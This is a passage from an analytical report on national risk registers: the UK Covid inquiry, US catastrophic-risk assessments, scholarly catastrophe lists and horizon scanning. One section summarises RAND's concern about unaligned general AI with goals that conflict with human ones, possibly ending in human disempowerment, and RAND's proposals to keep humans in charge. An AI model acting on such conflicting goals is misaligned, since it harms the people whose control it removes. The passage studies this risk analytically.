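It also found that officials planned for the effects of disease and not for preventing its spread, and that they paid too little attention to knock-on effects, including those of the government's own response. It found that they neglected people whom poverty or poor health made vulnerable, and did not connect the assessment to what services could do. Some officials had seen these problems. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister in 2013 that departments used the assessment only "variably" for prevention, and repeated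 the point in 2014. In July 2019 the next adviser, Patrick Vallance, wrote to the Cabinet Office that the method did not capture links between risks well enough.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office's emergencies secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the use of a single pandemic scenario. She said that several would have taken more staff than the secretariat had, and that a good system identifies capabilities and adapts them quickly. The staffing argument is reasonable for most of the register, since a second scenario for every risk would double the work, but it is weaker for the risk that officials ranked highest. The Cabinet Office's 2020 register did include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks at three different scales.

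The 2019 assessment included variations on the influenza scenario. In a moderate one, 65,600 people died, and in an extreme one, the virus killed 10% of the people it made ill, or 3.28 million. Officials noted that such a pandemic could lead to school closures and restrictions on gatherings, and could cost trillions of pounds. But the virus was influenza in every variation, and planners worked mainly from the central scenario.

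Hancock told the inquiry that planning for the wrong virus was a smaller error than the "flawed doctrine" of dealing with a disaster instead of preventing it. He had an interest in this argument, because he had been responsible for the strategy for 18 months before Covid-19, but it is partly right. Even a plan for a coronavirus would have failed if planners had assumed that containment was hopeless. But the two errors are hard to separate. Influenza takes only one to three days to cause symptoms, which leaves little time to find and isolate contacts, so doubts about containment were sensible for influenza. Officials were wrong to apply those doubts to every virus that might spread widely. Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, "half" agreed with Hancock, but added that a government still needs a plan for when everything else fails.

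A worst-case scenario can also slow decisions after an emergency begins. Mark Sedwill, cabinet secretary in early 2020, told the Covid inquiry that the government had concentrated too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic, had warned in 2010 that people might read such scenarios as predictions.

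### Recommendations and changes

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry made ten recommendations. It asked the government to replace the single worst case with a range of scenarios for each kind of risk, and to assess prevention, combined risks and the effects on vulnerable people. It also called for one strategy for emergencies that affect the whole country, reassessed at least every three years. It recommended moving the lead on preparing for such emergencies from individual departments to the Cabinet Office. Ministers have kept departments in the lead, but the Cabinet Office now has plans for taking over.

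Before the inquiry's report, the Department of Health and Social Care had already replaced the influenza pandemic in the 2022 classified assessment with a pandemic of any new pathogen, making no assumption about how it spreads. In its reply to the inquiry, the UK government said it had set up a single Cabinet committee for resilience, brought more outside challenge into risk assessment and designed a national programme of exercises. It then ran Exercise PEGASUS, which the Cabinet Office calls the largest pandemic exercise in British history, and published a new pandemic strategy in March 2026.

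The government has been slower to act on the main criticism. In July 2026 the Cabinet Office reported that it was still reviewing its method, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and that it would start applying the lessons in 2027. That will be three years after the inquiry reported and six years after the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended considering several scenarios.

The *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), published by the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), the successor to Public Health England, covers England and sets out separate scenarios for influenza, a novel coronavirus and other threats. Planners can use it to compare the two respiratory viruses, which they cannot do with the national register.

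### Whether "disease X" is influenza renamed

"Disease X" is the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has yet identified. In its 2026 guide, the UK government rates the impact of this risk as catastrophic and puts its chance of happening within five years at 5–25%. The government assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms, but says the real share could be higher or lower.

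The likelihood is reasonable. The five pandemics since 1918, including Covid-19, imply a probability of about 4.6% a year, or 21% over five years. Counting only the two most deadly in Britain, those of 1918 and 2020, gives about 9% over five years, though two events are very little evidence. Both figures are inside the band. The health department's 2019 estimate for severe influenza, 1–2% a year, works out at 5–10% over five years, so officials could have reached the new score without any new evidence about unknown diseases.

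The severity figures look even more like those for influenza. CLTR noted that the 2023 register's scenario for an unspecified disease assumed that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital treatment and 2.5% would die, and that officials took both figures from the 2011 influenza strategy. According to UKHSA, the influenza scenario in the new health assessment also has more than half the population with symptoms and 4% of them in hospital.

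The change of name still has some practical value, because an official can no longer argue that a new disease belongs in the small category since it isn't influenza. The Cabinet Office also says that its planning now covers all five routes of transmission. Judging by UKHSA's list of infectious themes, these appear to be through the air, by contact, through the gut, through blood or sex, and through insects. Planning for every route matters because masks, for example, do little against a virus that mosquitoes carry.

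The public description gives no incubation period or rate of spread, and does not say whether people can pass on the disease before they feel ill. These facts determine whether testing, tracing and border checks can work. In February 2020 the government's scientific advisers discussed a table, later released by the Government Office for Science (2020), that compared the influenza worst case with the estimate for Covid-19 at the time. It included how fast cases doubled and how long people stayed infectious, so scientists needed these figures as soon as they had a real disease to assess. They could not have known the figures in advance, but they could have prepared for several combinations.

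The inquiry suggested planning for fatality ratios from 0.01% to 10%. If half of a population of 69 million fell ill, between about 3,500 and 3.5 million people would die. No single scenario can represent that range, and a government would not close schools for a disease at the low end. The "disease X" entry is much more useful for planning how many hospital beds or mortuary places to provide than for deciding whether to try to stop a disease or live with it.

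The register also still has a separate entry for outbreaks of emerging infectious diseases, with Ebola and hantavirus as examples. Covid-19 looked like that kind of outbreak in January 2020 and was a pandemic by March. Contact tracing that starts in response to an outbreak has to be able to expand for a pandemic, and the inquiry's strongest criticism of the old arrangement was that nobody had planned for that expansion.

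### Planning for shared consequences

The main defence of an incomplete register is that general capabilities are useful whatever causes an emergency. A hospital needs the same generator whether a storm, a cyber attack or a broken transformer cuts off its power. The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) says that such flexible arrangements give "some degree of preparedness against unforeseen risks". In its example, a flood causes 1,000 casualties, a terrorist attack 400, an industrial accident 200 and a riot 50, so planners prepare for 1,000 casualties from any cause.

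The response to Covid-19 partly supported this argument. Plans for excess deaths and staff absence did not depend on the virus, and officials had designed them for something worse than Covid-19. Lawyers had drafted a Pandemic Influenza Bill, which ministers adapted into the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. Britain's clinical research network, which existed for ordinary medicine, recruited patients fast enough to show by June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. Oxford scientists built their vaccine on a method they had already tried against MERS. The government could also borrow heavily to pay for the response, and its total Covid-19 spending will exceed £376 billion.

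The influenza-specific preparations were much less useful against Covid-19. Tamiflu and Relenza block an enzyme that influenza viruses have and the Covid-19 virus lacks. The advance contract for influenza vaccine was no use either. Masks and gloves were useful, though staff who cared for infected patients also needed gowns. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the inquiry that influenza had "proved an imperfect model for Covid-19".

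The most serious failure was in capabilities that officials did not have at all, such as mass testing and large-scale contact tracing. Planning for consequences that many risks have in common made this gap hard to see. Officials took their planning figures from scenarios, and because they left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario, they had no figure for how many tests a country might need each day. A power cut does its harm at once and planners deal with the results, but an epidemic does most of its harm over months, and what a government does in the first weeks changes the total. To act in those weeks, officials have to know about the cause as well as the consequences.

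They had also left out the consequences of the response itself. Lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. In 2022 the government's pandemic preparedness board called the lack of any risk assessment for such measures "a significant gap". George Osborne, chancellor from 2010 to 2016, told the inquiry that, as far as he knew, no Western finance ministry had planned for a whole population staying at home for months. The Treasury argued that it lacked the resources to plan in detail for every contingency. But it could have prepared a few options useful in more than one kind of emergency, such as a way to pay the wages of people who could not work.

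Several senior witnesses still preferred general capabilities to detailed plans. Vallance said nobody could keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, and Christopher Wormald, who ran the health department, thought the department had relied too much on plans. The inquiry also wanted adaptable capabilities, but argued that officials need a range of scenarios to find out which capabilities they lack. South Korea's preparations support this argument. Its testing system was a general capability, and it existed because officials had based their planning on a disease other than influenza.

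In 2026 the Cabinet Office had a separate team challenge its internal review of 23 response capabilities for the first time. The review measures them against the planning figures from the reasonable worst-case scenarios, so it may still miss a capability that none of those scenarios requires.

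## Catastrophe lists set by US law and by scholars

British departments choose the risks on their register, but the United States has tried two other methods. In 2011 federal officials listed events that would do at least a set amount of harm, and in 2022 Congress named a group of catastrophes in a statute. Academics who study global catastrophic risk, the risk of serious harm to human well-being worldwide, have also made lists, and some of their lists include a category for dangers nobody has thought of.

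### The American assessment of 2011

In 2011 the Secretary of Homeland Security led an assessment of the incidents that most threatened the country, to support a presidential directive on preparedness. According to the *Strategic National Risk Assessment Unclassified Documentation of Findings*, it was the first national risk assessment in the United States. The results are mostly classified, but the Department of Homeland Security's *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (2011) lists the 23 events and the rules for choosing them.

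Officials chose events by their consequences, setting a minimum financial loss for some and a minimum number of casualties for others. Unlike the British rules, their published rules include no minimum probability.

| Event | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
| Earthquake, flood, hurricane, wildfire | More than $100 million in direct losses |
| Accidental food contamination | 100 people in hospital and a response by several states |
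| Accidental chemical release | One death off the site, or one death anywhere plus evacuation or sheltering |
| Dam failure | One death |
| Armed assault, attack with explosives | One death or injury |
| Cyber attack on data | $1 billion in losses |
| Cyber attack on physical infrastructure | One death or $100 million in losses |
| The other 12 events, including nuclear terrorism and space weather | None |

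The last row let officials include an attack that killed few people but frightened many. The other thresholds are low, and the department expected many of the events to happen more than once in ten years. Such minimums keep small events off a list but don't prompt anyone to propose very large ones. The department also admitted that where officials had relied on historical records, they might have underestimated rare and severe incidents, especially accidents.

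Officials considered only events with a distinct beginning and end and a clear connection to homeland security. That excluded chronic problems such as illegal immigration, cancer and car accidents, as well as economic and demographic trends. They left electric grid failure, plant disease and transport failure for possible later editions. An update, the *2015 Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), kept roughly the same scope but made an exception for climate change.

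The homeland security test had a large effect on the list. A terrorist group's nuclear bomb was included but a nuclear war between states was not, presumably because that is a matter for the Pentagon. Three years after Lehman Brothers failed, the list had no entry for a financial crisis, and the department mentioned failures of the financial system only as something a cyber attack might cause. The pandemic entry was for influenza, with a quarter of the population falling ill. The department added that planners should consider other diseases with pandemic potential, which was more than British officials did in their scenarios.

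The Americans handled scores better than the British. They estimated six kinds of harm, including deaths, economic costs and psychological distress, and kept them separate because they thought no single measure could cover them all. This meant that averaging could not make a disaster that was terrible in one respect look moderate. They also compared events only to within a factor of ten.

### The list in the 2022 Act

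Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. Its definitions, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the US Code, describe a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and an existential risk as one that could cause human extinction. They list severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technologies.

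The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress within a year and every ten years after that. The report must contain a comprehensive list of potential threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood", and expert estimates of the combined risk over the next 30 years. The British register, by comparison, covers no more than the next five years.

Naming hazards in law prevents a problem Britain has, where a department can leave supervolcanoes off the list because none of its staff are responsible for volcanoes. Statutes are hard to update, but Congress partly avoided this difficulty by calling the named hazards "examples".

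The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gave the assessment to a research centre that RAND, a non-profit research organisation, runs for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered only the six hazards that Congress had given as examples. They took "emerging technologies" to mean artificial intelligence and synthetic biology, and treated synthetic biology as a cause of pandemics. They reasonably warned that other such risks could emerge at any time and that governments would need to keep looking for them, but they did not produce the comprehensive list that Congress had asked for.

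### How RAND assessed likelihood

Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified research on each hazard. The table gives the likelihoods from their summary. The third column converts them into the chance of at least one event in 30 years, the period in the Act, assuming the yearly chance stays constant.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Chance in 30 years | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 m across (destroys a city) | Every 100 years | 26% | Geological record and astronomical observation |
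| Asteroid about 300 m across (destroys a country) | Every 100,000 years | 0.03% | Same |
| Asteroid about 3 km across (global devastation) | Every 10 million years | 0.0003% | Same |
| Supervolcano | About every 15,000 years | 0.2% | Clear that such eruptions happen; poor on when, where and global effects |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | From about 0 to over 38% | Direct effects well understood, indirect ones less so |
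| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; over 4°C less than 1% | Not converted | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | No figure; human behaviour raises it, medicine may make it less severe | None | Strong that natural pandemics will increase, little on engineered ones |
| AI | "Deeply uncertain" | None | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

A supereruption, with a five-year chance of about 1 in 3,000, would easily clear the old British floor of 1 in 20,000 over five years. A 300-metre asteroid is exactly at the floor, counting impacts anywhere on Earth. A 3-kilometre asteroid, the only one of the three hazards that could kill most of humanity, would be excluded because it is a hundred times less likely than the floor.

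RAND traced how each catastrophe might unfold, what it would do to people, ecosystems and institutions, and where somebody could intervene. It did not make probabilities the main product because it judged the evidence too thin for several hazards, which are either new or have only very old precedents. It also argued that asking experts for numbers would probably not help much with a danger that nobody understands well, and that the hazards come from such different processes that ranking them by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal".

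It also rated its own confidence. It was highly confident that humanity would recover from a non-catastrophic event, and moderately confident in its understanding of how people recover from catastrophes, since there are historical cases. It had low confidence in its understanding of how a catastrophe turns into the collapse of civilisation or into extinction. (Readers who know the technical terms should be careful here, because the report's use of "aleatory" and "epistemic" uncertainty is roughly the reverse of the usual one.)

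This is more honest than a precise number would have been, but it does not fully meet the law's requirements. Congress asked for estimates of individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", but it also asked for an estimate of the combined risk, without that condition. RAND's summary does not give a combined estimate. It reports that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade, but not whether the risk is closer to 1% or 20%.

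### What RAND wrote about AI

Willis and colleagues described two kinds of danger from AI. It could worsen existing risks such as nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, and might end in "human disempowerment". Their chart of evidence and geographic reach shows AI's effect on existing risks separately from "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning a system with broad human-level abilities and goals that conflict with human ones.

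They wrote that the likelihood depends on what people decide about the safety and use of AI systems. AI risk appeared to be increasing, but they were too uncertain to say by how much. They also thought that decision-makers should weigh the harms of AI against its benefits, which they could not do for an asteroid because it has no benefits to weigh.

Their suggestions for reducing the risk from AI included building safe systems, pausing development until safety protocols exist, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions, and being able to modify or withdraw a system that causes harm. They marked response and recovery "not applicable" because the ways such a catastrophe might happen were too uncertain. They did this for no other hazard, and even for nuclear war they suggested measures such as stockpiling food and medicine. This is odd, because many of the consequences they feared from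 AI, such as failing infrastructure, are ones that emergency planners already prepare for.

### The register ordered in 2025

President Trump ordered a different kind of list in the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), signed on 18 March. The national security adviser was to coordinate a National Risk Register by 13 November 2025. The register was to quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, related systems and the people who use them, and to inform intelligence work, federal budgets, and investment by states and companies. Read literally, "natural and malign" omits accidents, such as a dam failing through poor maintenance or the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024.

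The register was still unfinished almost a year after the deadline. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), itself a year late, describes it as still to be implemented. On 26 October 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure, published a strategy that included helping the White House develop the register, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*.

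The order also directed officials to rewrite preparedness policy to "move away from an all-hazards approach". The policies for review included the directive behind the 2011 assessment. According to the 2026 strategy, the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility", mainly because disasters cost taxpayers more and more, and the federal government pays for even routine ones. CISA's strategy also gives all-hazards approaches lower priority.

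How much this changes risk assessment is unclear. The administration wants states to pay for ordinary emergencies, and the federal government to concentrate on what the White House's *Presidential Message on National Preparedness Month* (2026) calls "the greatest risks and catastrophic incidents". CISA plans to concentrate on infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm, which is also a way of planning from consequences. The administration's objection to the all-hazards approach does not seem to extend to registers that put storms and sabotage on a common scale, which British planners would call all-hazards assessments.

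The larger change may be in which catastrophes are considered. The 2026 strategy calls for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The 2022 Act, which the order does not mention, requires a list that includes very unlikely threats. An official who followed the strategy closely could leave a 3-kilometre asteroid off the register, but the law would still require the department to include it in its next report to Congress, due by the end of 2033.

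### Scholars' lists and the place for unknown risks

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Milan Ćirković, an astronomer, edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008. They counted a disaster that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion as a global catastrophe, and one that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion as too small. They left the threshold between those figures vague. Even $10 billion is a hundred times the 2011 American threshold for a flood. They grouped the dangers into natural events, unintended consequences and hostile acts. Besides the hazards that Congress later named, the book has chapters on exploding stars, physics experiments, nanotechnology and a permanent totalitarian government.

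The editors chose the chapters, and no department had to agree to take responsibility for the result. That freedom made the list longer, but it still included only risks that somebody had already written about.

A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, tried to get round this. Eleven of its twelve risks are fairly specific, such as nuclear war, ecological catastrophe and bad global governance. The other, listed as "Uncertain Risks" in Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (2015), covers unknown consequences, including dangers nobody has identified and many that seem too far-fetched to list individually. Pamlin and Armstrong estimated a 0.1% chance that risks in this category would permanently end civilisation or kill everyone within a century.

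The category makes sense because small risks add up. Suppose there are forty unrelated and unusual dangers, each with a 1 in 25,000 chance of happening over five years. Each falls below the old British minimum of 1 in 20,000, but the chance that at least one happens is about 0.16%, or 32 times that minimum. Officials who screen risks one at a time would miss this combined risk.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave a much higher figure in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance that an unforeseen risk of human origin would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century at about 1 in 30, the same as for engineered pandemics and more than thirty times his estimate for nuclear war. He stressed that all these numbers were rough. A list drawn up in 1930 would have had no entry for nuclear weapons, which is a good reason not to set the chance of an unforeseen catastrophe at zero.

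But Ord's figure is about 33 times that of Pamlin and Armstrong for roughly the same thing, and no evidence could easily settle which is closer. Planners cannot use either figure to work out how many hospital beds they need. The category of unknown risks is useful mainly as a reason to spend something on looking for new dangers, and as a warning against treating the total of the named risks as the whole risk. It is also easy to leave out. The contents of the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) include chapters on nuclear warfare, pandemics and AI, and short pieces on quantum computing and a nearby black hole, but nothing on unknown risks.

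### Classifying by what fails

Shahar Avin and colleagues at Cambridge proposed a different way of organising the subject in *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018). They ask three questions about any scenario:

- Which critical system fails? These range from the physical conditions that life needs, through the human body and ecosystems, to social and technical systems such as food distribution.
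- How does the harm spread around the world? It may travel through air or water, along networks that people have built, or by copying itself, as a virus does.
- Why does nobody prevent or contain it? The fault may lie with individuals, groups or institutions, or with the lack of any institution that could deal with it.

A supereruption illustrates the scheme. On a hazard list it is one entry, a volcano that ejects about 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. In the scheme, local damage from ash and lava matters less than the sulphur gases, which spread through the upper atmosphere, dim the sunlight and cool the climate for years. Agriculture is the critical system that fails worldwide, followed by the trade that moves food to countries that cannot grow enough. Prevention fails because there is no known credible way to stop an eruption, and containment could fail because governments ban food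 exports to protect their own people and nobody can overrule them.

A list with an entry for "supervolcanoes" leaves out smaller eruptions, even damaging ones. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia was about a tenth of the size needed to count as a supereruption, but it led to failed harvests in Europe and North America the following year. Eruptions the size of Tambora's are much more frequent than supereruptions.

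Another way to identify risks is to start with the food supply and ask what could make harvests fail in many countries at once. Soot from a nuclear war, dust from an asteroid impact, or a crop disease spread by trade in seeds and grain could all do so. Both the British and the American lists left out severe plant disease. It may look like a problem only for farmers, but it belongs alongside nuclear war as a possible cause of worldwide food shortage.

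Researchers already knew about crop disease and Tambora, but the scheme shows that they lead to the same failure as more famous catastrophes. It gives no probabilities, and its categories are broad enough to fit almost any frightening scenario, so somebody still has to decide which combinations are plausible. For a government, it would work best as a check after the register is drafted. Officials could go through the critical systems and ask whether any listed scenario makes each one fail on a large scale.

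### The largest risks and the planner's budget

Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, two New Zealand researchers, argued in *Risk Analysis* in 2023 that national risk assessments leave out almost all of the largest risks. They also showed that the ranking of risks depends on choices that governments seldom explain, such as the time horizon, the scenario and how heavily to discount future harm. They then made assumptions that favoured leaving catastrophes out: they used simple measures of probability and impact, discounted the future substantially, and counted harm only to people alive at the time. Global catastrophes still came out as far more important than their absence from the registers suggests.

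RAND's figures can illustrate the argument for Britain. Assume that a supereruption would kill 10% of the population, or 6.9 million people, mostly through hunger. At a 1 in 15,000 chance a year, that averages 460 deaths a year. An accident that would kill 200 people and has a 5% chance of happening within five years averages two deaths a year, but it would get a much higher likelihood score on the matrix.

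Planners can object, partly on moral grounds, that nobody can budget using such numbers. Willis and colleagues summarise the moral dispute and quote the political scientist Joseph Nye, who warned of a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one" if policy gave full weight to everyone who might ever live. Critics also worry that attention to remote catastrophes takes money from people who are suffering now. These are serious objections to some arguments for reducing existential risk, but Nye's does not apply to Boyd and Wilson, who left future generations out.

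The practical version is stronger. A budget depends on how much harm a measure would prevent, and multiplying an enormous loss by a tiny guess can justify almost any spending. But this problem comes from guessing, and some tiny probabilities are well known. The chance of a 3-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth is about 1 in 10 million a year. If the impact killed everybody in Britain, the average would be 6.9 deaths a year. At roughly £2 million per death prevented, close to the figure the government uses when it appraises road safety, complete protection would be worth about £14 million a year. That is a small, usable figure, and it could pay for a share of the telescopes that look for asteroids.

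The same calculation is useless for nuclear war because estimates of its probability range from negligible to over 80% in a century. The highest estimate implies a chance of nearly 8% over five years, which would score 4 out of 5 on the British scale, while the lowest would score 1. RAND gave no number for AI that could be used in the calculation.

Planners can still prepare for some of these risks without settling the probabilities. Food reserves, or an agreement with neighbouring countries not to ban exports in a shortage, would help after an eruption, a nuclear war or a crop disease. The case for these measures rests on the combined chance of all three, so it is hard to make in Britain, where each scenario is scored separately.

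## Horizon scanning for risks not yet on any list

A category for unknown risks does not help anyone find them. The usual way to look for them is horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs, or "weak signals", of developments that are not yet widely recognised. Many organisations scan, but few have checked years later what became of their findings.

Conservation scientists have run an annual horizon scan since 2009, led by William Sutherland, a zoologist at Cambridge. Each year a panel publishes a list of about fifteen threats or opportunities that could affect wildlife around the world and that most conservationists know little about.

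### How the conservation scan works

*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, by Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, describes the seventeenth scan, in which a panel of 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers worked in five steps.

1. Collecting. Each member submitted two to five issues, after consulting colleagues and contacts. The panel consulted about 700 people in all and produced 96 issues. The organisers dropped six about current funding cuts and merged two pairs of duplicates, which left 88.
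2. Scoring. Each member confidentially gave every issue a single score from 1 to 1,000 for its novelty and potential impact over the next five to ten years. People tire as they work through a long list, so the organisers sent it out in three different orders. They then converted the scores to ranks.
3. Shortlisting. The organisers kept the highest-ranked issues but removed those that more than 55% of the panel had already heard of, unless members made a case for keeping one. This left 35.
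4. Discussion. Members each researched four or five issues that somebody else had submitted, and the panel debated all 35 at a workshop in September 2025.
5. Rescoring. Members scored each issue again at the end of its discussion. The 15 with the highest median ranks made the list.

The final list included the effect of weight-loss drugs on demand for farmland and the plastic cable that fibre-optic drones leave behind in Ukraine, which can trap birds and mammals.

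A dangerous but familiar problem scores poorly under this system. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* (Sutherland, Aveling and colleagues, 2014) explained that a score of 1 could mean either that an issue was well known or that it was unlikely to do much harm. The list is therefore meant to add to what conservationists already know, not to rank the largest threats to wildlife.

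The procedure avoids several obstacles that keep dangers off national registers. An issue doesn't need a department to own it or a minimum probability. Confidential scoring also helps counter the reluctance to disagree that evaluators found at the IMF, since a junior member can give a senior colleague's favourite issue a score of 1. In the 2014 round, whoever suggested an issue could not be among the first three people to speak about it.

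The panel's contacts still limit what it can find. For the 2026 scan, only a little over 10% of the people consulted were from outside Europe, North America, Australia, New Zealand and Japan.

### What became of the first fifteen topics

In *Ten Years On*, Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019) revisited the 15 topics of the 2009 scan. They reviewed the research on each topic, counted how often scientific papers and news reports mentioned it, and scored how far its importance had changed.

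| Outcome by 2019 | Topics |
|---|---|
| Major increase in importance | 5, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and environmental uses of mobile sensing |
| Moderate development | 6 |
| Low effects | 1 |
| Did not emerge | 3 |

The successes were not obvious in advance. In a 2010 survey of large conservation organisations, about three-quarters had not heard of microplastics as an issue, and more than half had not heard of synthetic meat. By 2018 awareness had risen for all fifteen topics, but the share of organisations working on a topic had risen for only nine and fallen for six. The reviewers also found little sign that panel members had simply promoted their own fields.

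Five major successes out of fifteen is a good result, but it is hard to say how good. The organisers assessed their own scan, and they partly measured attention, some of which the scan may have created. They also had no comparison group, though the submissions rejected in each round could serve as one. In the 2014 round the panel chose 15 issues from 81, so somebody could check whether the other 66 have grown less. If they have grown just as much, the successes are due to the people who submitted ideas, and the panel's scoring added nothing.

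The review did not count the important developments that the panel missed. The organisers suggested in 2014 that a scan could be judged by whether it reduced the proportion of emerging issues that nobody identified. This is a better test than the success rate, but it requires a list of everything that emerged. A rough version would be feasible by counting how many of the conservation problems that became prominent between 2009 and 2019 were among the panel's topics or submissions.

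Later retrospectives are less thorough. In the 2026 edition, the panel reviewed only six issues from 2016. One was artificial superintelligence, which the panel said had developed rapidly, although most of the evidence it cited concerned AI that identifies species and processes images and sound. The World Economic Forum similarly took credit for its 2007 entry on asset prices.

Another of the six was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement in force since 2021 bans it for at least 16 years, so the feared harm has not happened. A reviewer who counted only harms that occurred would call the warning a false alarm, even though it may have helped prevent the harm. The panel admits that nobody can tell whether its scans affected what happened next.

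Other fields have copied the method. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, a similar scan in 2017 identified "platform technologies" for responding to pandemics, meaning methods of making vaccines that scientists can adapt to a new disease. Many Covid-19 vaccine candidates came from platforms first used against influenza, SARS or Ebola.

### Novelty against plausibility

A signal is weak because people can interpret it in more than one way. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) distinguishes real warnings from "noise" (a random fluctuation or a fault in the detection system) and from a "blip" (a real but temporary change with little significance). If online searches for conjunctivitis, an eye inflammation, rise sharply, the cause could be a new virus, a bad pollen season (a blip) or a change in how the search engine counts queries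 (noise).

If scanners wait for stronger evidence, other people will have noticed the issue too. *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019) explains that the organisers of the conservation scan try to balance novelty against a realistic chance that an issue will materialise. Any balance they choose will produce false alarms. For example, if 3 of 100 weak signals are real and a panel flags 15 signals, including 2 of the real ones, 13 of its flags are false alarms.

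| | Real | Not real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 84 | 85 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Only 2 of the 15 flagged signals, or 13%, are real, but that is more than four times the 0.45 expected if the panel had picked 15 signals at random. The panel also judged 86 of the 100 signals correctly. A panel that flagged nothing would have judged 97 correctly but missed all three real signals, so overall accuracy is a bad way to assess a scan.

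As with warnings of a financial crisis, whether 13 false alarms are too many depends on the cost of responding. With 2 real dangers caught among 15 signals, the exercise is worthwhile if catching one early is worth more than 7.5 times the cost of following up a signal. Reading half a page on each issue easily passes this test, but writing a scenario for each and buying equipment to match might not. The conservation scan has run on about £9,000 a year, so it relies mostly on its members' time.

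A panel can improve its success rate by choosing safer topics. If it had picked 15 issues that everybody was already discussing, nearly all would have turned out to matter, but nobody would have learned anything. The 55% rule guards against this, so a rate of five in fifteen is more impressive than the same rate would be for a list of familiar risks.

### What an insurer looks for

Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, has published an annual list of emerging risks called SONAR since 2013. Underwriters, client managers and risk specialists submit and comment on ideas through an internal platform, according to its website. For *SONAR* (2025), staff chose eight emerging risks for their novelty, dynamics or urgency, and because they thought insurers should pay attention to them.

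According to Insurance Journal (2015), the company defines emerging risks as new or changing risks that are hard to quantify and whose possible effect on business is not yet sufficiently taken into account. The last condition serves the same purpose as the novelty criterion in the conservation scan. It excludes any danger that insurers already include in their prices, however large.

Staff also sort the risks by likely impact, when they might materialise, and which line of insurance is most exposed. So a danger is more likely to appear if it could lead to claims. Actuarial Post's *Report examines emerging risks reinsurance and society face* summarises one edition, which warned about biased and opaque algorithms, an obvious source of lawsuits against the companies that use them. A famine among people with no insurance would cost the industry little. Insurers commonly exclude war from ordinary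 policies, which gives underwriters less reason to raise it. Swiss Re acknowledges that its themes do not reflect the whole range of emerging risks facing the industry or the company itself.

A list like this is useful to a government because the people who compile it lose money when they overlook something. But the government also needs other lists to cover harms that nobody insures.

Swiss Re's statements about SONAR are too modest to test. In 2015 it said that many of the topics might never become significant risks but "some definitely will", which would be true of almost any list. Its chief risk officer, Patrick Raaflaub, has said the report is "not about forecasting the future". But because staff assign each topic a timeframe, an outsider could repeat the conservation scientists' exercise on the 2015 edition. Swiss Re could do it better, because it could count insurance claims as well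 as news stories.

Companies seem to scan mainly by asking their own staff, since BCI found that internal risk assessment was the most common method. Its members' main worries for the next five to ten years were cyber security, climate risks and AI. Only 3.4% named a pandemic or similar disease as a top concern, although British officials rate a pandemic as one of the two most severe risks on the register.

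### Government scanners and the register

The parliamentary committee that criticised the Treasury in 2015 also examined the government's horizon scanning. According to the UK Parliament's summary, the Cabinet Office's team had five people, while its Canadian equivalent had about 25 for a much smaller population. Those figures may be well out of date. The committee thought that five people could not even gather what departments already knew, let alone combine it. Its chair gave the example of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, where the Chief Medical Officer and the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, had put their knowledge together too late.

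The committee noted a growing awareness that scanning and risk assessment should be coordinated, but the register's rules make this difficult. Mirror life, one of the issues in the 2026 conservation scan, is an example. The term refers to cells built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Such cells might evade immune defences and existing antimicrobial drugs. Nobody has made one, and the panel calls their feasibility uncertain because scientists have not yet built mirror versions of the machinery that copies genes and makes proteins.

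Mirror life would probably have failed the British screening rules of 2016 and 2019, and at best would have ended up on the reserve list. The health, science and environment departments could each have left another to propose it. Nobody could have shown that an accident was likely enough to qualify, and an attack would not have counted while nobody was able to carry one out.

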